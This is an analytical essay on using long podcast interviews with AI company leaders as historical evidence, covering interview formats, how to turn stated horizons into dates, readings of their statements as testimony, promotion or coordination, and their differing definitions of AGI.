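# Long podcast interviews with AI company leaders as historical evidence

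## The interviews, the people and the shows

Since about 2020, the heads of the leading artificial intelligence companies have given long podcast interviews, most often on the Lex Fridman Podcast and the Dwarkesh Podcast. The interviews run from about forty minutes to several hours. The speakers explain how their systems work and how their companies hope to make money, and the host usually asks when machines will match people at mental work and how dangerous that will be. Several speakers have returned to the same host after two or three years, so a reader can compare what a person expected in 2023 with what he expected in 2026, in his own words. The obvious drawback is that every speaker had a company to promote.

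A few terms come up in almost every conversation. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all of the mental work people can do, though each speaker sets the threshold differently. Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power ("compute"), more data and more training time. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. A company releases a model with open weights when it publishes the parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can run or change the model.

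Scaling matters most for the forecasts because it gave the speakers a trend to extend. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, one of the guests, said that combining some compute and data with a neural network of a certain size produces results, and that increasing all three improves them. He said companies liked this because it was a low-risk way to spend money, whereas research may turn up nothing.

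### The speakers

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and has led it since 2019, according to HotNews.ro's *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman*, a Romanian profile. The board removed him in November 2023 and took him back within days.

Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI on its early language models before he co-founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. He has been its chief executive since.

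Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million (Observer, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts*). Hassabis was chief executive from the founding until he stepped down in August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*). He is now chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Legg has stayed at the lab throughout. He is its Chief AGI Scientist and leads the technical teams that work on AGI safety. In September 2026 he launched an institute for public discussion of AGI (CNA, *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*).

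Sutskever was a doctoral student in Toronto when he co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that set off the present boom in neural networks. He then worked on machine translation at Google, as The Robot Brains Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever explains the origins of deep learning* relates, and in 2015 helped found OpenAI. He was its chief scientist until 2024. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that he took part in Altman's removal and afterwards founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.)

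Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook in 2004 and has run it ever since, renaming the company Meta in 2021. Meta released its Llama models with open weights, and he has had to defend that choice in interviews.

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, was another of OpenAI's founders. He left its board in 2018 and started a rival, xAI, in 2023. xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026, in a deal that The Information's *Inside Musk’s Merger, Palantir’s Impressive Revenue Growth, New Disney CEO* (2026) put at $250 billion. Musk sued OpenAI over its original non-profit mission, and a jury rejected his claims in May 2026, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy" In The US*.

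Four of the seven, Altman, Amodei, Sutskever and Musk, founded OpenAI or worked there. When one of them talks about a competitor, he is often talking about a former colleague, and sometimes about someone he has sued or tried to oust.

### The format

A guest and a host talk in front of cameras, and the show publishes the video and audio with few cuts, usually with a transcript. The Hassabis episode of July 2025, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Demis Hassabis* (2025), lasts 2 hours 34 minutes. Patel, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, talked with Sutskever that November for 96 minutes. The Musk episode, Dwarkesh Podcast's *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space* (2026), lasts 2 hours 49 minutes. Instead of the usual single host, it has John Collison, the president of the payments company Stripe, asking questions alongside Patel. It opens with Musk asking, with an expletive, whether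 they really have three hours of questions. Most broadcasters would have cut that exchange, so its inclusion suggests light editing, though it can't show whether anything else was cut.

Interviews of that length cover many subjects. Musk's episode moves from data centres in orbit to humanoid robots, Chinese manufacturing and his time in government, and the chapter on alignment takes up about 23 of the 169 minutes. Fridman's outline for the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, from 2020, begins with AlexNet and ends with the meaning of life, and the chapter on how to build AGI lasts eleven minutes. In Sutskever's first interview with Patel, in 2023, they covered "time to AGI" in the first six minutes. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, from the same year, has chapters on bioterrorism, China and whether Claude is conscious. A two-hour recording may therefore contain only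 a few minutes of forecasting, and the rest is mainly useful as evidence of the assumptions behind the forecast.

Long interviews also give the host time to follow up on an answer. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*, recorded in early 2026, Amodei said that AI was already almost there for software engineering. Patel asked by what metric. Amodei then distinguished several things that listeners had confused: the share of code lines a model writes, the share of an engineer's whole job it can do, and the fall in demand for engineers. He called the first "a very weak criterion". Without the follow-up, a reader would probably have taken the original remark as a claim about jobs.

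The hosts are openly friendly, however. Fridman introduced Sutskever in 2020 as "one of the most brilliant and insightful minds ever" in his field. In *Demis Hassabis*, a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he credited DeepMind with some of the most incredible AI systems in the history of computing. Patel went to OpenAI's offices for his first interview with Sutskever. The second Sutskever episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast carried an advertisement for Google's Gemini 3 model, and two of DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis and Legg, had already been guests on the show. This doesn't mean that the hosts went easy on anyone. Patel told Amodei that he thought one of the industry's favourite explanations for slow adoption was "cope". But unlike a court, these hosts depend on guests agreeing to come back.

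A news interview is shorter, and the reporter or editor decides which sentences the public sees. Fortune's editor-in-chief interviewed Hassabis for 45 minutes at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and the magazine published the recording with a bulleted list of topics. Fortune also published a news story about the Musk episode two days after its release. *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’* (Ma, 2026) led with the national debt. A historian who used only press coverage would see the most quotable line without the question that prompted it.

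Staff can check every sentence of a prepared speech beforehand, and nobody interrupts the speaker. Podcast guests have less protection, but they still consider the legal risks of what they say. When Collison asked whether SpaceX would sell shares to the public to raise more money, Musk said he had to be careful, because talking up a company before its shares go on sale can delay the sale, and then he moved on to physics.

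In a deposition, which is sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial, the opposing side picks the questions and can show the witness his own emails. A court reporter takes down every word, and lying can be a crime. A podcast guest is not bound by such rules and may exaggerate, change the subject or decline to answer. Collison's own show, Cheeky Pint, is very informal. Its episode *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) begins with host and guest drinking beer and Collison saying that they are going off script.

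The written versions also vary. *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from the Lex Fridman Podcast, includes a warning that people typed it and may have made errors, and its timestamps link to the video. Patel has written that he wants his transcripts "reworded to read like essays", so his published text is not verbatim.

### The main interviews, 2020 to 2026

Altman alone gave at least five podcast interviews in the second half of 2026, most of them on shows for founders and investors. Chinese outlets published condensed translations of three. 茄子 (2026), in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, dates the release of his conversation with Ti Morse on Relentless to 26 July. 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, covered his appearance on Invest Like The Best, and 新浪网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) covered his talk with David Senra. Condensed translations are unreliable for exact wording, so the recordings are a better source for quotations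 from these three interviews. The most recent of the five is his interview with Raj Shamani, the host of Figuring Out.

In the table, "over" means the length is based on when the last chapter starts, so the full recording is somewhat longer. "By" means the date is that of a report on the interview. A dash means the length is unconfirmed.

| Date | Speaker and post at the time | Show | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
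| 2020 | Sutskever, chief scientist, OpenAI | Lex Fridman Podcast | over 1 h 32 min |
| 2022 | Hassabis, CEO, DeepMind | Lex Fridman Podcast | – |
| 2023 | Altman, CEO, OpenAI | Lex Fridman Podcast | – |
| 2023 | Sutskever, chief scientist, OpenAI | Dwarkesh Podcast | over 41 min |
| 2023 | Amodei, CEO, Anthropic | Dwarkesh Podcast | over 1 h 56 min |
| 2023 | Legg, co-founder, Google DeepMind | Dwarkesh Podcast | – |
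| 2024 | Hassabis, CEO, Google DeepMind | Dwarkesh Podcast | – |
| 2024 | Altman, CEO, OpenAI | Lex Fridman Podcast | – |
| 2024 | Zuckerberg, CEO, Meta | Dwarkesh Podcast | – |
| 2024 | Amodei, CEO, Anthropic | Lex Fridman Podcast | – |
| 2025 | Zuckerberg, CEO, Meta | Dwarkesh Podcast | – |
| 23 July 2025 | Hassabis, CEO, Google DeepMind | Lex Fridman Podcast | 2 h 34 min |
| 25 November 2025 | Sutskever, founder, Safe Superintelligence | Dwarkesh Podcast | 1 h 36 min |
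| 5 February 2026 | Musk, CEO, Tesla and SpaceX | Dwarkesh Podcast | 2 h 49 min |
| Early 2026 | Amodei, CEO, Anthropic | Dwarkesh Podcast | over 1 h 47 min |
| 26 July 2026 | Altman, CEO, OpenAI | Relentless | – |
| By 29 July 2026 | Altman, CEO, OpenAI | Invest Like The Best | – |
| By 26 August 2026 | Altman, CEO, OpenAI | David Senra | – |
| 29 October 2026 | Altman, CEO, OpenAI | Cheeky Pint | over 49 min |
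| By 4 November 2026 | Altman, CEO, OpenAI | Figuring Out | – |

### From a stated horizon to a date

A speaker's timeline is his forecast of when AI will reach some stated level. Speakers usually give it as a distance: "five years", "a decade". Call that the stated horizon. To compare two interviews from different years, one has to turn the distance into a date:

implied arrival date = date of the interview + stated horizon

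The sum is trivial, but it is easy to go wrong without it. Take three imaginary speakers who each give one interview a year.

| Interview | Speaker A | Speaker B | Speaker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 years → 2030 | 10 years → 2032 | 13 years → 2035 |
| 2023 | 7 years → 2030 | 10 years → 2033 | 10 years → 2033 |
| 2024 | 6 years → 2030 | 10 years → 2034 | 7 years → 2031 |
| 2025 | 5 years → 2030 | 10 years → 2035 | 4 years → 2029 |

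A says "eight years" in one interview and "five years" in another three years later, so his predicted date has not changed, though a listener may think he has become more excited about AI. B sounds steady because he says "ten years" every time, but his predicted date gets a year later with each year that passes. Only C's date has moved earlier. His horizon shrinks by three years for each year that passes, which brings the date forward by two. In general, the date moves by the time elapsed plus the change in the horizon, so it stays fixed only when the horizon shrinks by the time elapsed.

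Musk's forecast is easy to date. On 5 February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Podcast that space would be the cheapest place to put AI in 36 months, and probably closer to 30, which gives February 2029 or August 2028. Amodei's answers from early 2026 need more care. He gave a 90% chance of reaching a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, meaning AI that outdoes leading experts in most fields and works on its own for long periods. That gives 2036. A moment later he said that AI would do coding from end to end in one or two years, which gives 2027 or 2028. The dates differ because he was talking about different abilities, with different degrees of confidence. 2036 is the date by which he would be surprised not to have the geniuses, rather than his best guess for when they will arrive.

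Legg names a year rather than a horizon. He gives a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, and CNA reported that he was still comfortable with that figure in September 2026, which made the horizon a little over two years. Legg's 2028 and Amodei's 2036 don't show that Legg expects AGI eight years sooner, because Legg gives his date even odds, Amodei is nearly certain of his, and the two men have different systems in mind.

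The date given for an interview can be slightly off, because shows release episodes some time after recording them. In 2020, Fridman told listeners of the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and Sutskever had talked before the outbreak of the pandemic. A lag of a few months matters a great deal when a speaker promises something in three to six months, though it hardly matters over a ten-year horizon.

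## Three ways to read what a company leader says in an interview

In November 2025 Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI was returning to an "age of research". He said scaling had dominated from about 2020 to 2025, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He was at OpenAI when it built GPT-3, which helped convince the industry to scale, so his opinion carries some weight. But he also had an obvious reason to say that ideas now matter more, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, had less compute than its rivals. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. Whatever Sutskever's reasons, an investor who believed him might put money into a small research lab instead of a data centre.

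The same few sentences from Sutskever can be read as candid testimony, as promotion, or as coordination, meaning speech that changes what other people do. The first two readings are competing explanations of why he said them. Coordination is about their effect on his listeners, so it can be true whether or not he was being candid.

### Candid testimony

The case for taking the interviews at face value is that it's hard to talk for two hours as if you believe a forecast you don't. A leader who gives a false date for AGI has to fit other answers to it, such as how many chips the company needs and when it will turn a profit, and a well-informed host will ask about those too. Patel, for example, asked Sutskever how his company would tell a good idea from a bad one without its rivals' computers. Sutskever replied that the rivals use much of their compute to run models for customers, and that they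 also have to pay for salespeople and product features, so the gap in research is smaller than it looks. Patel responded with the OpenAI estimate, then asked how the company would make money. Sutskever said that for now it was just doing research, and that the answer "will reveal itself". A press office probably wouldn't have written that answer for a company that had raised $3 billion from investors.

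Even Sutskever's refusals to answer are useful evidence. When Patel asked why people learn so much more easily than models do, Sutskever said he had a lot of opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. In a prepared speech, he could have left the subject out without anyone knowing he was withholding something.

Guests also have some reason to be careful if they expect an interviewer to bring up their recorded claims later. In early 2026, Patel reminded Amodei of a forecast he had made three years earlier, that by about 2026 an hour's conversation would hardly be enough to tell an AI system from a generally well-educated person. Patel thought the forecast had held up, but asked why such a system still couldn't take over large parts of office work.

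Some listeners study the episodes as closely as the hosts do. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, posted the day the episode was released, comments on its main claims. According to the post, little else is known about Safe Superintelligence, so a long interview with its founder is one of the few sources an outsider has.

Historians who work with interviews hold a more cautious version of this view. Alessandro Portelli, an Italian oral historian, argued in a 1979 article that the subjectivity of spoken accounts is a strength, according to a summary by the USC Shoah Foundation. He held that oral sources show what people wanted to do and what they believed they were doing, as well as what they did. A statement can therefore be wrong about the facts and still be good evidence about the person who made it. If a chief executive said in 2022 that AGI would arrive by 2025,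 he was wrong, but the recording is still evidence of what he expected, or at least hoped, at the time.

A recording may not settle whether a speaker expected something or only hoped for it. Portelli insisted that there are still such things as "falsehood, manipulation, and error", in a passage that the University of Texas School of Information quotes in *Diverse Personnel in Libraries*. *A Dialogical Relationship. An Approach to Oral History* describes oral sources as something the historian helps to create, because they wouldn't exist in that form without his questions. Many AI timelines likewise exist because a host asked for a number.

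The argument from candour is weakest in calling these interviews unscripted. A chief executive who gives the same forecast on several shows a year will become fluent in it whether he believes it or not. He may also come to believe it through repetition, in which case he is sincere but the forecast is still a product of his job.

### Promotion

*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, is the fullest statement of the promotional reading. Bender and Hanna define hype as inflating a person or a technology until people feel they must buy or invest early or miss out, and they list podcast interviews among its longer forms. Their own podcast began as a running commentary on a long piece of hype, a blog post by a Google researcher.

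Bender and Hanna apply the argument to warnings as well as promises. Late in 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests, who included an Anthropic co-founder and OpenAI's head of preparedness, for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will bring catastrophe on humanity. The answers ranged from zero to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna call this an imaginary metric with no data behind it. They think it makes the people who build the systems "appear powerful" and draws attention away from harm that has already happened. One of their examples is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters in 2020 after a facial recognition system misidentified him.

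On this view, a leader who warns that his product might end the world is also advertising it, because the warning implies that it's the most powerful product anyone has ever made. Investors, recruits and politicians can draw that conclusion without sharing his fear. Walters (2025), reviewing the book in *The ouroboros of hype*, highlights the claim that "doomers" add to the hype by exaggerating the industry's importance.

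Critics can do the same by accident. Two years after writing *Hype is a weaponized form of optimism* (2022), Vinsel criticised academics who attack the technology industry. According to the summary in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that they denounce the damage technology does but then study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet and which can hardly be causing that damage. A critic who studies the dangers of a machine that doesn't exist has accepted the seller's claim that it's coming.

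Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes the charge of self-interest more bluntly. "Don't listen to CEOs," he told Axios in May 2026, because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he was talking about forecasts of mass unemployment and told people to listen to economists instead. Predictions of AGI also help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware and energy (Fortune, 2025).

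LeCun has a stake too. He founded a company, AMI Labs, as Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) mentions, and while he was at Meta he worked for one of Anthropic's competitors. He also hasn't always attributed his opponents' forecasts to salesmanship. In a Threads post covered by The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, he offered two explanations for why Amodei warns about AGI and keeps working on it. Amodei was either dishonest or morally corrupt, or he had a "huge superiority complex", and LeCun added that he was "deluded" about the dangers and power of current systems. If the second explanation is right, Amodei is sincere, and his interviews are accurate evidence of what he thinks.

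Bender and Hanna allow that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, but say that what matters is whether it sells. That is reasonable advice for a customer but less useful to a historian, who wants to know what the speaker expected. They finished the book in late 2024, so the part of their case that depends on the technology being weaker than its makers claim needs checking against everything released since. Their argument about incentives doesn't depend on how capable the technology is.

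A bigger problem is that the promotional reading can explain almost anything. On this reading, a leader is selling AI whether he is cheerful about it or frightened of it. Yet some warnings must hurt the companies, since they invite regulation and can put customers off. LeCun himself complains that they have made some school students depressed. The reading can't be tested unless its supporters can name something that a promoter would *not* say.

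### A sponsor in the same business

The shows also have commercial interests. In an advertisement that ran with Sutskever's 2025 episode, Patel gave a first-person endorsement of Gemini 3, which is made by Google, a competitor of Sutskever's company. He praised it for finding connections he hadn't anticipated and for running small experiments for him with "zero bugs". About two minutes into the interview, Sutskever describes asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user complains about that one, it brings back the first.

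The sponsorship shows that Patel took money from a company whose products and competitors his guests discuss, and that he praised one of those products himself, so readers should discount that praise. It doesn't show that Google chose the guest or saw the questions, or that Sutskever gained anything from it. Sutskever did mention Gemini, saying that, judging by posts on Twitter, Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He went straight on to say that the data for pre-training would run out, which makes the remark seem less like a plug. The quotation at the top of the episode's page, above an advertisement for Gemini, is his remark that "these models" generalise "dramatically worse than people".

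If the money had an effect, it would more likely be on what Patel leaves out, which can't be seen from a single episode. Checking would require comparing the questions he asks people at Google with those he asks their rivals, before and after the deal.

### Speech that changes what other people do

Sociologists who study expectations about technology are less interested in whether the speaker is sincere. Harro van Lente argued in 1993 that people treat a statement about a future technology as a promise that calls for action, rather than as a description to check later. The promise attracts attention, guides research and gives managers a reason to approve that research. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006), an editorial by Borup, Brown, van Lente and colleagues, belongs to the same school. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) summarises the school's interest as the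 way a promise brings in the investment, talent and legitimacy that make it more likely to come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, observed that in fields such as clinical biotechnology, expectations matter most before a product has proved its worth, when investors still have to keep paying. An AI company that raises money without a product is a fairly clear example.

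The standard example is Moore's Law. Gordon Moore noticed a regular improvement in computer chips, and the industry gradually turned his observation into a schedule. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the Semiconductor Industry Association built that schedule into its technology roadmaps, so that chipmakers, investors and governments could plan around the same rate of improvement. Each firm then had to keep pace because it expected the others to. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", and it would have been one whether or not he had been trying to sell anything.

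AGI is a looser target because AI companies don't agree on what it is, whereas engineers could measure a chip every year to see whether they were on schedule. Belief in a research programme can also help it raise money without making the research work. The coordination reading explains why so many people might work towards the same date, but it doesn't show that they will reach AGI by then.

Sutskever gave Patel something close to an insider's account of the process. He said that "scaling" is just one word, but a powerful one because it "informs people what to do". Everyone started doing the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas". He was describing the word's effect on the whole industry, including his former employer, and he didn't suggest that anybody had used it dishonestly.

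Fear, like hope, can coordinate people. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that the mixture of the two keeps AGI "perpetually almost-here" and pressures investors to act. But the effects may not favour the speaker. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment, and a frightening one may attract regulators' attention.

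This reading also undermines part of the case for candour. Someone who trusts the interviews takes an hour of technical detail as a sign of sincerity. *The Compulsory Imaginary*, which is about essays by the leaders of AGI companies, argues that the specific technical claims in those essays serve partly to make the larger vision credible. Both may be right, since Sutskever can know a great deal about pre-training and his listeners can, because of that, give his views on superintelligence too much credit.

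### What each reading predicts

The readings lead to different expectations about evidence from outside the interviews.

| Evidence | Candid testimony | Promotion | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private documents | The same dates and worries as in public | Longer timelines or milder fears in private; notes on how a forecast will go down with investors | Rivals, investors and officials cite the forecast in their own plans |
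| Spending | The company commits its own money in line with its date | Forecasts run ahead of commitments and get bolder before a fundraising | Other organisations spend more after the forecast |
| Revisions | Dates move both ways, following technical results | AGI stays a few years off, and old dates lapse without comment | Leaders' dates drift towards one another |
| Statements that hurt the speaker | Fairly common, some of them unprompted | Rare, or useful to the speaker in some other way | No prediction about how common they are, but listeners react to them |

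Some of these tests are weaker than they look. A company that spends less than its forecasts seem to require may just be afraid of bankruptcy. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic couldn't safely buy enough compute for all the demand he expected, because the company would be finished if the revenue didn't come. Private documents, which a later section examines, are better evidence than a podcast, but executives also try to impress colleagues and investors in private. A speaker who always says "ten years", like the imaginary Speaker B, might be trying to keep investors interested, or he might have no idea and be giving a round number.

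Statements that hurt the speaker are probably the most useful, except for warnings about danger, which Bender and Hanna count as advertising. An admission that the product is disappointing, or that the date may slip, is much harder to explain as a sales pitch. Sutskever told Patel that his company might change its plan of going straight to superintelligence "if timelines turned out to be long, which they might". Amodei, whose company sells a coding model, put the speed-up from current coding models at only 15 to 20 per cent.

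## What the leaders mean by AGI

Judging whether a forecast of AGI was right requires knowing what the speaker would count as AGI, and the seven leaders have quite different criteria. Some have also changed their criteria or stopped using the term between interviews.

### The tests

Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" in the early 2000s, when Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had once employed him, wanted a title for a book about machines with broad abilities. Mark Gubrud, a physicist, had already used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology, but it hadn't caught on. When Legg suggested it, the term described a kind of research and didn't specify what a machine had to be able to do to qualify. By 2023 Legg had a threshold. He told Patel that an AGI is a machine that can do the sorts of mental things people can typically do, and possibly more. He has since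 called this level "minimal AGI", to distinguish it from a "full AGI" that would match what the most exceptional people have done, such as developing a new theory in physics.

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The programmer Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the same wording in a copy from March 2019 and no change since. "Most" might mean most jobs, most tasks or most wages. Systems that only match humans don't qualify, and unpaid work doesn't count. The work that counts can also change over time, because people may stop paying much for a task once machines do it cheaply.

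Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system that can do everything the human mind can. At Davos in January 2026 the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, reminded him that he had forecast a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit. The wording is hers, as transcribed by speech recognition software for the World Economic Forum, but he answered without correcting it. He said that the models of the day could work on existing problems, but that coming up with the question or theory in the first place was "much much harder", and he called this the highest level of scientific creativity. In July 2025 he had suggested a concrete test to Fridman, which was to train a system only on what people had written by 1900 and see whether it arrived at relativity, as Einstein did. Nearly everyone alive would fail this test. It compares the machine with the best that humans have achieved,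 whereas Legg, who founded the same lab with Hassabis, compares minimal AGI with a typical person.

In the introduction to that Davos recording, Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the Forum, gave a second, much lower bar for AGI. He said the Forum's council on AGI had a working definition of it as a system that can do tasks requiring human-like cognition in a range of digital settings. He thought some systems could already do this to some extent.

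Amodei would rather not use the word. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay of October 2024, called AGI an imprecise term that had gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype". He preferred "powerful AI" or, less catchily, "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". By powerful AI he meant a model, or several working together, with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
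- It has every means of working that a person has at a computer, such as text, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
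- The copies can work separately or together, as colleagues do.

He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The number and speed of the copies depend on chips as much as on the model, so a company could have a genius-level model some time before it could run enough fast copies to make up the "country". His other predictions also depend on the threshold, because the essay is mostly about what could happen in medicine and economic development in the five to ten years *after* powerful AI arrives. People who disagree about whether it has arrived will therefore also disagree about when those years began.

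Amodei has kept to this definition better than most. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, repeats the text from 2024. Interviewers have been looser. At Davos, Beddoes said he had forecast a model that could do "everything a human could do" at a Nobel laureate's level across many fields, which leaves out his limit to work at a computer. In February 2026 Patel told him that nobody now doubted AGI would come this century, and asked why he thought it was one year away rather than ten. Amodei answered with a forecast for "what I call" a country of geniuses. The published episode still has a chapter headed "If AGI is imminent, why not buy more compute?", so anyone searching it for Amodei's AGI date will find his forecast presented under Patel's term, AGI.

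In January 2024 Zuckerberg told The Verge that Meta was now aiming for general intelligence. He admitted that he had no one-sentence definition, but said that breadth was what mattered. In July 2025 he published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone, and on an earnings call the same day he defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. Taken literally, that is a higher bar than Amodei's, which covers most relevant fields. But much of the letter describes an assistant that knows its user well and helps with personal goals, perhaps through glasses, which wouldn't require surpassing people in every way.

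Musk set the bar for AGI at the smartest human in an April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. A machine could therefore pass Legg's minimal test years before it passed Musk's.

### Sutskever's objection

Sutskever thinks the term "AGI" has misled people about what to build. He told Patel in November 2025 that it caught on as a reply to another term, "narrow AI". A chess program could beat Kasparov but do nothing else, so critics asked for a machine that could do everything. Later, pre-training on more text made models better at nearly everything, so it seemed to be the way to build such a machine. In Sutskever's view, the two ideas together "overshot the target", because by that standard "a human being is not an AGI". People start with some basic skills, lack a huge amount of knowledge, and learn the rest as they go.

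Sutskever would aim for something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Its makers would send it out to work, and it would learn on the job. Patel summarized this as a mind that can *learn* to do every job, as opposed to a finished mind that already knows how, and Sutskever replied "Yes". Patel attributed the finished mind to the OpenAI Charter "or whatever", but he misremembered the Charter, which defines AGI by most economically valuable work, not every job.

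Sutskever seems to be right about the history. Goertzel and Legg did want to distinguish their subject from programs that could do only one thing. But whether a human is an AGI depends on the test. Any ordinary adult passes Legg's test, which uses the ordinary adult as its standard. No single person passes the Charter's, because nobody outperforms everyone else at most kinds of work. A person would need Einstein's ability in physics and everyone else's talents to pass Hassabis's.

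Sutskever's own target is harder to check from outside, because a machine could meet it on the day of its release without being able to do a single job. Its makers would then have to wait and see how fast it learned. The forecast of five to twenty years that he gave Patel was for the arrival of that learner. A reader who takes it as a date for machines doing most jobs has left out the time the machine would need to learn them.

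### One path, three dates

Suppose that AI improves along the path below. The figures are invented.

| Year | Share of an ordinary person's mental tasks it can do | Share of paid work, by value, at which it outperforms people | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 90% | 20% | Solves problems that people set |
| 2029 | 100% | 35% | Solves problems that people set |
| 2031 | 100% | 55% | Suggests some useful hypotheses |
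| 2035 | 100% | 80% | Produces a theory as original as relativity |

In the table, minimal AGI arrives in 2029, the Charter's AGI in 2031 (if "most" means more than half by value), and Hassabis's in 2035. Three people who agreed on every figure could still disagree about whether AGI was three years off or nine, because they were using different definitions. The order could also change. A system might beat people at most paid work while still failing at some puzzle that any child can do, and then the Charter's AGI would come first.

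Now take one speaker who believes in this path throughout. In 2026, with Hassabis's test in mind, he says that AGI is nine years away, which gives 2035. In 2027 a different host reads him the Charter's definition, and he says four years, which gives 2031. One year has passed and his horizon has shrunk by five, so the implied date moves by:

1 + (4 − 9) = −4

The newspapers report that he has brought AGI forward by four years, although he hasn't changed his mind about anything.

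Switching definitions can also hide a real change in a forecast. If progress falls two years behind, the date for meeting the Charter's test might slip from 2031 to 2033, and the date for minimal AGI from 2029 to 2031. A speaker who had promised "AGI by 2031" on the Charter's test could still say 2031 by switching to the minimal definition. This is harder to catch because the stated year stays the same. Researchers can guard against it only by recording the definition along with the date, and by treating a forecast given without a definition as vaguer than it sounds.

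### Altman's changing usage

Altman has used the term in more ways than any of the others. In his February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans" and as the focus of OpenAI's mission, clearly a goal the company hadn't reached. A month later, just after GPT-4 came out, he told Fridman that he obviously didn't think OpenAI had shipped an AGI.

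In March 2024, Fridman asked Altman when AGI would come. Altman called the question "very poorly formed" because people meant such different things by AGI, and thought it made more sense to ask when a system would have some particular ability. In December 2024, he told the New York Times's DealBook Summit that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and matter much less, with a long stretch between it and superintelligence. In his January 2025 post *Reflections*, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", though he didn't say what that understanding was. He added that OpenAI was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence.

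In August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5, Sam Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term". In December he told Alex Kantrowitz, on the Big Technology Podcast, that AGI had more or less passed by without changing much so far. He proposed that people settle on a definition of superintelligence instead: a system that would make a better president, chief executive or head of a large laboratory than any person could, even one assisted by AI. Early in 2026 he told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI or come very close, then said he meant this as a "spiritual" statement rather than a literal one.

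When Altman suggested in December 2025 that AGI might already have been reached, he can't have meant AGI as the Charter defines it. If machines had outperformed people at most economically valuable work by then, people's lives would have changed enormously, and he was remarking on how little they had changed. So he had a weaker standard in mind, which he didn't state, while the Charter's remained his company's official definition. In his defense, the term is vague, and he had been complaining about that for almost two years.

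### What the word was worth to Microsoft

For several years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison has traced the resulting clause through the companies' later announcements. In its early form, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached AGI. Both the board that removed Altman in November 2023 and the reconstituted board after his return held that power.

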